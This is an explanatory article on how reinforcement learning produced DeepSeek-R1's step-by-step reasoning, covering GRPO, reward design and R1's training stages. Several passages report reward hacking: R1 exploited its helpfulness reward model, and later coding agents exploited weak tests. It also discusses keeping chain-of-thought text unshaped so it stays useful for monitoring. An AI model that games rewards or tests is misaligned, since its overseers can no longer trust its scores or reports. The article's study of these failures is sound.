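# Reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1: how reinforcement learning produced step-by-step reasoning, and what followed for AI safety

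## What is a reasoning model, and what came before DeepSeek-R1?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. An ordinary chat model tends to answer a hard mathematics question in a few lines, while a reasoning model may first write thousands of words as it tries a method, drops it, tries another and checks the result. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 but did not disclose how it was trained. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, DeepSeek-R1, and published both the model and an account of its training. Technology shares fell sharply within days.

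### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). To produce text, including a chatbot's replies, a program repeatedly picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

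The first and largest stage of training uses existing text. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This produces a base model. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

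To make the model more useful, developers usually go on to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses by predicting them token by token. This takes far less computation than the first stage, but somebody has to supply the responses, and imitation doesn't directly train the model to do better than its examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the model of the same name, argues that human-written solutions often leave out the parts a learner most needs, such as checking a result or going back over a doubtful step.

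Reinforcement learning (RL) does without the example response. In its vocabulary the model is a policy, π, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation, and the reward, r, is a number that scores what the policy did. For a question q the policy writes a response o, some procedure computes r(q, o), and training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the average reward:

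J(θ) = E[ r(q, o) ], with o drawn from π_θ( · | q)

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a sum and four of them end in the right number. Those four earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. Without showing the model a solution, the training process then updates it to make the text of the four somewhat more likely and the text of the six somewhat less likely. The process repeats with the next batch of questions.

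Developers of earlier chat assistants trained a second model on human judgements of which answers people preferred, and used its scores as the reward. For verifiable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests, an ordinary program can do the scoring. DeepSeek used tasks of this kind to produce the reasoning in R1. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not restrict what the model writes before it.

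### Why written steps help

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the effect with a problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The model had to work out how many apples the cafeteria then had. It gave 27 when the prompt led it to answer at once. When prompted to show its working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

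Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, which limits the computation available for that token. DeepSeek-V3, the model family R1 is built on, applies about 37 billion parameters to each token, whether that token is a comma or the answer to an olympiad problem. If the answer has to come first, the model must do the subtraction, keep the result and do the addition in one pass. If it can write "23 − 20 = 3" beforehand, the 3 becomes part of the input to every later pass, and the addition can start from there. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", meaning a memory that the model carries forward by writing it down.

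*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument mathematically. It treats the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, as a kind of circuit and examines which problems it can solve as the input grows. A transformer that answers directly can perform only about as many sequential operations as it has layers. If its depth and numerical precision stay constant, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. If the same transformer writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided its internal vectors grow slowly with the input. A chain of steps that grows only with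 the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds much more. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) records that, with no limit on the chain, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer.

Li and colleagues also tested the theory by training transformers on four artificial tasks. One task, addition modulo a number, is easy to split into parts that run in parallel. The other three seem to require one step after another. Composing permutations, for instance, is like following five cups through a long series of shuffles. On those three tasks, transformers that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while transformers that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

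These theorems describe what a model could compute with the right parameters, but they don't guarantee that training will find those parameters. They do fit what people see in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model's accuracy was 20.6% with intermediate steps and 5.2% without them. The 2026 paper itself found that written steps helped only on tasks thought to be inherently sequential.

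Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra passes alone could explain the gain, whatever the model writes in them. They prompted a model to output a row of dots, as long as the equation it would have needed, and then the answer. It did about as well as when it answered at once. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either. Nobody had trained that model to use dots, so the test can't rule out that some model could learn to, but it suggests that the gain came from the content of the steps. Wei and colleagues left open whether the written steps are also a true account of how a model reached its answer.

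### From prompting to o1

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. Without training the model further, they put eight worked examples before each question, and the model continued in the same style. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

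Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were optional. They added the words "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. On an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On a test of everyday common sense, however, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One sentence can't teach a model arithmetic, so the ability must have been in the model already, and the prompt brought it out. This point comes up again in the dispute over what RL adds.

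When prompted to reason step by step, a model writes the sort of working it has seen people write. Prompting doesn't train it to produce working that leads to correct answers more often, but reinforcement learning (RL) can.

OpenAI seems to have developed reasoning models first. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published in September 2026, the company's chief scientist recalled that an internal project called "RLSlow" produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, in mid-2023 (Pachocki, 2026). This is one participant's recollection three years later, given without data. If it is right, OpenAI knew more than a year before the public did that this training could be scaled up.

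The public learned of it on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and credited its abilities to large-scale RL on its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% according to the announcement's text and 9.3% according to its appendix. OpenAI also reported that accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time spent thinking.

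Outsiders learned that OpenAI had used RL, but not which algorithm, tasks or reward, so they could not reproduce its striking result. They also could not examine the model's reasoning, because OpenAI showed users a summary written by the model instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI said it did this for user experience, for competitive advantage and to keep the raw text useful for monitoring. If developers train a chain of thought to look acceptable, they can no longer rely on it to reveal problems, and OpenAI did not want to show users an untrained one. Pachocki later said that the main motive was to protect the reasoning from this pressure, and that stopping competitors from training on it came second.

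### DeepSeek and the release of January 2025

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had co-founded, funded the company and owns it. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a "mixture of experts" model. Many of its layers consist of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them to run for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but uses only 37 billion for each token because the router activates just 8 of 256 experts at a time. DeepSeek judged the base version, V3-Base, to be the strongest open base model then available.

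DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base, so V3-Base is the cleaner baseline for judging what R1's training added. The chat version of V3, which DeepSeek's own tables compare with R1, is a poor baseline because DeepSeek had already used an R1-series model to teach it some of its reasoning.

The release of 20 January 2025 contained eight models:

| Model | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL only, with no SFT beforehand |
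| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT and RL in alternating stages |
| Six distilled models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 series | SFT on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 |

R1 was the product that followed the R1-Zero experiment. DeepSeek also used R1 to make six smaller models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. These six models had some of R1's reasoning ability, and a small laboratory could afford to run them. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

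DeepSeek (2025) released the code and models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them, and explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. Licensing is a little more complicated for the distilled models, because the Qwen and Llama models they are based on came with their own licences. DeepSeek published the weights (the model's parameters) and a technical report but not the training data, so nobody could repeat the work exactly. Its release notice therefore overstates how open the release was by calling it "fully open-source".

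Researchers nevertheless got a combination that OpenAI had withheld. The report described the algorithm and the reward, so other groups could try the method on their own models. With the weights, researchers could run R1 without DeepSeek's permission, retrain it and study its internals. R1 also writes its chain of thought as visible text between two marker tokens, so anyone could read the reasoning, measure it, or use it as training material.

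The method and the weights were more useful together than either would have been alone. Without the weights, outsiders would have had to trust the results or pay for a large training run to check them. The weights alone would have shown that such a model exists, which o1 had already done. With both available, along with V3-Base, researchers could compare the same model before and after RL to see what had changed, or alter the reasoning partway through and see whether the answer changed too. Much of the evidence on whether RL creates new ability, and on whether written reasoning can be trusted, depends on this kind of access.

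People adopted R1 quickly. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes "Chimera" models that outside researchers had built from DeepSeek's released weights by June. By September, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in the article that almost all of that year's work on RL in language models might owe something to R1. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper for the journal *Nature*, pointed to other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe as evidence that pure RL can produce very high performance.

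As of December 2026, OpenAI has deprecated o1, and later reasoning models operate computers, work with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Pachocki wrote in September that they form a rapidly growing part of the economy.

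## How does rewarding correct answers lead a model to reason at length?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL alone, without showing it worked solutions, telling it to check its results or setting how long it should think. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives enough detail to understand most of how this happened.

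### One template, two rewards

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek put every training question into the same short template, which made an answer the natural continuation. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant thinks the problem through before answering. The reasoning goes between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags. The question comes last, and the model writes what follows.

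DeepSeek's template asked the model to reason before answering. It didn't recommend a strategy or ask for reflection, because the researchers wanted to see what RL would produce without such hints. Since the template asked for reasoning, the experiment can't show that a model would discover written reasoning by itself. It is closer to prompting a model with "Let's think step by step" and rewarding correct answers. RL could still change the length and content of the reasoning.

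A program scored each response for accuracy and format. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the accuracy reward was 1 if the answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. For code, the program ran the model's solution against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between the "think" tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

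DeepSeek's reasoning questions were in Chinese and English. There were about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming competitions, 8,000 on fixing bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but with four to eight options, a blind guess earns the accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time, and the program can't distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning.

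### Why DeepSeek did not use a model as the judge

A program can check answers to only some tasks, and a 1-or-0 reward gives no credit for a good solution with an error in the last line. A neural reward model, like those used to train earlier chat assistants, could grade almost anything and give partial credit. DeepSeek avoided one for R1-Zero because of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Over a long training run, RL tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Developers can retrain the reward model as flaws appear, but this takes more computation and complicates training.

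DeepSeek saw this happen elsewhere in the R1 project. When it trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The evidence is a single training curve, but it shows the failure DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to determine whether it is correct. People can't label enough steps for training, and labels from models may not be good enough. The process reward model is also learned, so RL can exploit its errors and produce steps that score well without being correct. DeepSeek found it useful for ranking finished responses, but not useful enough in large-scale RL to justify the extra computation.

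DeepSeek also dropped Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead at possible moves. A Go player has at most a few hundred possible moves, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend, but the search could then get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best. The search also depended on a second model to judge partial solutions, which DeepSeek found hard to train well. DeepSeek added that these failures don't rule out building a good reasoning model with either method.

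That left the simple rules. Rules can also have flaws, and later coding agents exploited weak tests, but a model would find it hard to get the right answer to an olympiad problem by a trick.

### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same question

A correct answer to a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong should be reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to an easy one, even though both earn a reward of 1. RL algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward on that question, from the reward. The difference is called the advantage.

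*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's own way of estimating the baseline. RL with GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. That model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, whereas for R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model almost a hundred times larger.

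For each question q, GRPO samples a group of G responses, o₁, …, o_G, and collects their rewards, r₁, …, r_G. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group vary. A response thus counts as good or bad only in comparison with other attempts at the same question. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to raise

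J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ) ]

with ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Here π_old is the model that generated the responses, and π_θ is the model being trained. The ratio ρᵢ starts at 1 and measures how much more or less probable response i has become since it was generated. Training raises J by increasing this ratio for responses with a positive advantage and decreasing it for those with a negative advantage.

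The ratio matters because the model changes while it is still learning from older samples. DeepSeek also ran the R1-Zero method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, generating 8,192 responses at a time and splitting them across 16 updates. By the sixteenth update, the model differed slightly from the version that had written the responses.

The clip function limits how far training can push the probability of any one response. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a response stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20% if it's good, or fallen by 20% if it's bad. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a good response could become 11 times as probable before the clip took effect. The lower limit became −9, which never applies because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

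The last term, βDᵢ, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref. This is typically the model from which RL started, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek estimates the drift as

Dᵢ = x − log x − 1, with x = π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q)

D is zero when both models give the response the same probability, and positive otherwise. If training has doubled the probability, x is 0.5 and D is about 0.19. If training has halved it, x is 2 and D is about 0.31. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the penalty was light, with β at 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged abrupt changes without keeping the model close to its starting point. Some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drops the penalty. That paper also defines the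 ratio separately for each token and averages over the response, but every token in a response still has the same advantage.

### A worked example

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, as R1-Zero did, and gets four right. If we count only the accuracy reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58.

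More generally, if a share p of the attempts is right, each right attempt gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)):

| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Sum over the right attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
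| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

A correct attempt is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one in its group, but problems that the model solves half the time have the most influence overall. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

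The format reward lets the model learn the format even from problems it can't solve. If all 16 answers are wrong but 12 of the responses use the tags properly, those 12 still score above the mean.

However, GRPO can improve a model's accuracy on a problem only if the model already solves it occasionally. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 attempts fail about 85% of the time. With a 5% chance, they all fail about 44% of the time. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's early experiments on smaller models failed. Neither a 7-billion-parameter model nor a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their responses tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

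Size can't be the whole explanation, since a small model with the right preparation could evidently benefit from RL. DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

### What PPO would have required

GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that developers already used widely for RL on language models. The clipped ratio comes from PPO, but PPO gets its baseline by training a separate network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. The value model is typically as large as the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three sets of weights in memory for PPO (the policy, the reference model and the value model) and two for GRPO. But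 developers who use GRPO often generate far more responses per question, because GRPO compares each response only with the others to the same question.

A good value model is also hard to train. Usually only the end of the response earns a reward, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* notes, so the value model must be trained to estimate the value of every earlier passage from that one number. Long reasoning makes this even harder. A response heading for a wrong answer at token 2,000 may contain a correction at token 5,000, so its early part is of little help in predicting how it will end.

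PPO also tends to handle the drift penalty differently, subtracting it from the reward at every token, so a longer response can accumulate a larger total penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this could have kept responses from growing.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using its 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions partway through an answer. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ at 1.0, it came close. GRPO's main advantage in this test was therefore that it needed less memory, computation and tuning. The comparison gives no evidence that long reasoning depends on GRPO.

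### How checking and backtracking spread

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response. When a correct answer follows 3,000 tokens of reasoning, training raises the probability of all 3,000, including any false starts and remarks that made no difference. This is a crude way to assign credit within a single response. Over many responses, though, a useless habit appears at about the same rate in right and wrong attempts, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel.

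The 16 attempts from the worked example can show how training makes a useful habit more common. Suppose four of them include a check of the result, and two of those four are right, compared with two of the other twelve. The advantages of the four checked attempts add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, while those of the other twelve add up to about −2.3. The update therefore makes checking more likely. If one of the four checked attempts and three of the other twelve had been right, the success rates would have been equal, each group's advantages would have added up to zero, and the update would not have favored checking.

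The next batch of attempts then contains slightly more checks, and the effect can build up over thousands of updates. The model can learn to drop a method that isn't working and try another in the same way. These behaviours only have to occur now and then in the model's own attempts and make a right answer more likely, so nobody has to define them or reward them directly.

This makes responses longer, because checks and second attempts take tokens. R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on length, so up to the maximum, a correct response of 20,000 tokens received the same reward as a correct one of 200. Some of the growth may also have come from a bias in GRPO's formula, which later researchers found can lengthen wrong answers.

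### What happened during the run

At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which gave 512 responses per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. With majority voting, in which the most common of many answers to a problem counts as the model's answer, R1-Zero reached 86.7%. Voting helps because wrong answers often differ from each other. A problem that the model solves in 40% of its attempts still counts as solved if no single wrong answer is as common.

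The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave a pass@1 of 71.0%. The figure of 77.9% comes from the version that *Nature* published that September, and the journal's press release on Nature Asia repeats it. DeepSeek probably took the newer figure from a later point in the same training run. A blogger who compared the two versions in *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)* observed that the original curve covered only about 8,500 steps. The blogger also suspected that DeepSeek had artificially extended the flat end of the newer curve, but had no evidence beyond its shape. The majority-vote figure is 86.7% in both versions. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, and 86.7% is 26 of them, so two somewhat different models could easily get the same score.

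R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. The MATH benchmark has five difficulty levels, and accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. In programming, R1-Zero earned a Codeforces rating of 1,444, higher than those of about 80% of human participants.

Memorised answers could inflate such scores, because V3-Base's training text ran to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a ten-word sequence with the test questions or their solutions, about six million in mathematics alone, but it acknowledged that this can't catch paraphrases. An exam held after the training is a better check. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, scored 75% on the 2025 AIME and 79.8% on the 2024 exam. Memorisation therefore seems to explain little of R1's score, and the same may be true of R1-Zero,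 which was trained from the same base model.

The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* described the growth in response length as an "intrinsic development within the model" and not the result of external adjustments. The later version reports that at step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. The old limit had probably cut off some attempts at hard problems. A response that stops before its final answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the limit would have penalised the longest reasoning whether or not it was leading to a correct answer. DeepSeek's original description may hold for the earlier growth, which took place under a fixed limit, but the jump at step 8,200 came from the researchers' decision to raise that limit.

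### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek illustrated the change in R1-Zero's reasoning with one response from an intermediate version. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared both sides, isolated the remaining root and squared again, which gave an equation in x⁴. A little later it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then wrote that it would work through the problem again step by step, and started over.

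DeepSeek presented this as an example of the model learning to spend more time thinking about a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. It called the episode an "aha moment" for the researchers too, because they had supplied only incentives and the model had developed the strategy without being taught it. Other researchers later disputed how much of this behaviour was new.

The published excerpt is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The equation in x⁴ is correct, so the visible lines contain no mistake for the model to notice, although DeepSeek left some lines out. The second attempt begins with the same squaring as the first, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so readers can't tell whether starting over helped. The excerpt does show that the model had begun to interrupt itself and go back, in strikingly human language. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek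 toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions during peer review at *Nature*. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the reviewers, welcomed the openness but told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, that it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

Three people listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check", and DeepSeek also counted these in the model's responses throughout the run. By the end, the count was five to seven times as high as at the start. This fits the account of RL reinforcing checks and second attempts. But the responses had also grown from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and a longer text contains more of almost every word, so the count doesn't show that reflection took up a larger share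 of the reasoning.

Use of the word "wait" rose more abruptly. The word hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But the spikes began around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the higher limit may account for some of them.

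## How did DeepSeek turn that experiment into a usable model?

R1-Zero could solve hard competition problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it gave only the final answer afterward. It was also poor at ordinary chatbot work. IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on it, while the chat version of V3, built from the same base model, scored 86.1%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model judges answers to everyday requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and V3 scored 70.0%.

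This is what one would expect from a training run that rewarded only right answers and the right tags. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and alternated SFT with RL in four stages. It tested the model after each one, and *DeepSeek-R1* calls the three intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (after "cold start" SFT) | Dev2 (after first RL stage) | Dev3 (after SFT on 800,000 examples) | R1 (after second RL stage) |
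|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

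### The cold start

DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which it called cold-start data. To make them, it sampled several R1-Zero responses to each question and kept those with a correct answer and a legible format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more following their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had V3 translate the reasoning into the language of the question and add a short, clean solution at the end.

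DeepSeek mainly wanted to make a better product, because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like someone thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns in the paper that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the style mostly reflects the company's own engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

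Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but its AIME score was almost 19 points lower, which DeepSeek attributed to the small dataset. The drop is a little misleading because Dev1 was a fine-tuned version of V3-Base, not of R1-Zero. V3-Base had solved about 16% of the same problems when R1-Zero's training began, so fine-tuning on a few thousand edited examples brought it most of the way to R1-Zero's score.

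### Paying for one language

The first RL stage largely repeated the R1-Zero method, with one more reward. V3-Base had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and a correct answer earns the same accuracy reward whichever language the reasoning is in. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

r_language = (words of the chain of thought in the target language) / (all words of the chain of thought)

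DeepSeek added this language reward, a number between 0 and 1, directly to the total reward. GRPO can give small differences in it a large effect. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy problem are right and have the right format, but eight are entirely in the target language and the other eight are only 90% in it. The mean language reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the consistent attempts get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones get −1. Those are the same advantages that right and wrong attempts get when half are right and half are wrong.

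DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training its 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model with and without it. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas without it the reasoning increasingly mixed languages as training went on. Mathematics scores stayed about the same with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly, a loss DeepSeek accepted to make the reasoning more readable. The test used a much smaller model than R1, so the effect on R1's own scores is uncertain. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad problems, where it scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. But the two models' training differed in many other ways, so the language reward may have had little to do with the lower scores.

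Dev2 recovered most of the earlier loss in mathematics and improved at programming. Its IF-Eval score hardly changed, which is unsurprising after a stage devoted to reasoning.

### 800,000 examples

DeepSeek then used Dev2 to write training data. It sampled several responses to each question in a large set and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. The RL stage had been limited to answers that a rule could check, but DeepSeek now also used V3 to judge some answers against a reference solution. DeepSeek also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

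This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. V3 generated a chain of thought for some of these, but simple messages like "hello" got a reply without one. Mathematics and code made up three-quarters of the final set, and science and logic contributed about 10,000 examples each. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

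DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this set, starting over instead of continuing from Dev2. Whatever Dev2 had learned by RL therefore reached the final model only through Dev2's written responses. Dev3 seems to have lost very little. It scored slightly higher than Dev2 on the AIME, perhaps because it had learned only from Dev2's successes. It improved most at code editing, for which DeepSeek had added software engineering data.

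### Two learned judges

The last stage was 1,700 steps of RL on a mixture of reasoning questions and general requests. No program can check whether a poem is good or advice is sound, so for the general requests DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair four times, in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of the winning and losing responses across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers. The harmlessness model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

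The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. The harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well, since harmful content could appear there too. Across the whole pipeline, the rewards treated the reasoning text as follows:

| Reward | What it scored | Did it depend on the wording of the reasoning? |
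|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answer, or code run against tests | No |
| Format | Tags around the reasoning | No |
| Language consistency | Words in the chain of thought | Yes |
| Helpfulness model | Final summary | No |
| Harmlessness model | Reasoning and final summary | Yes |

So two rewards acted directly on the text of R1's reasoning, and the SFT stages had already trained it to write in an edited style. OpenAI had wanted to avoid shaping o1's reasoning in this way.

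The helpfulness reward model was also the one that DeepSeek's model learned to exploit during RL. Its scores rose while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used the general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. This limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward model, and it also limits how much RL can teach the model about tasks like writing. *DeepSeek-R1* concedes that scaling up RL on tasks without a reliable reward is an unsolved problem.

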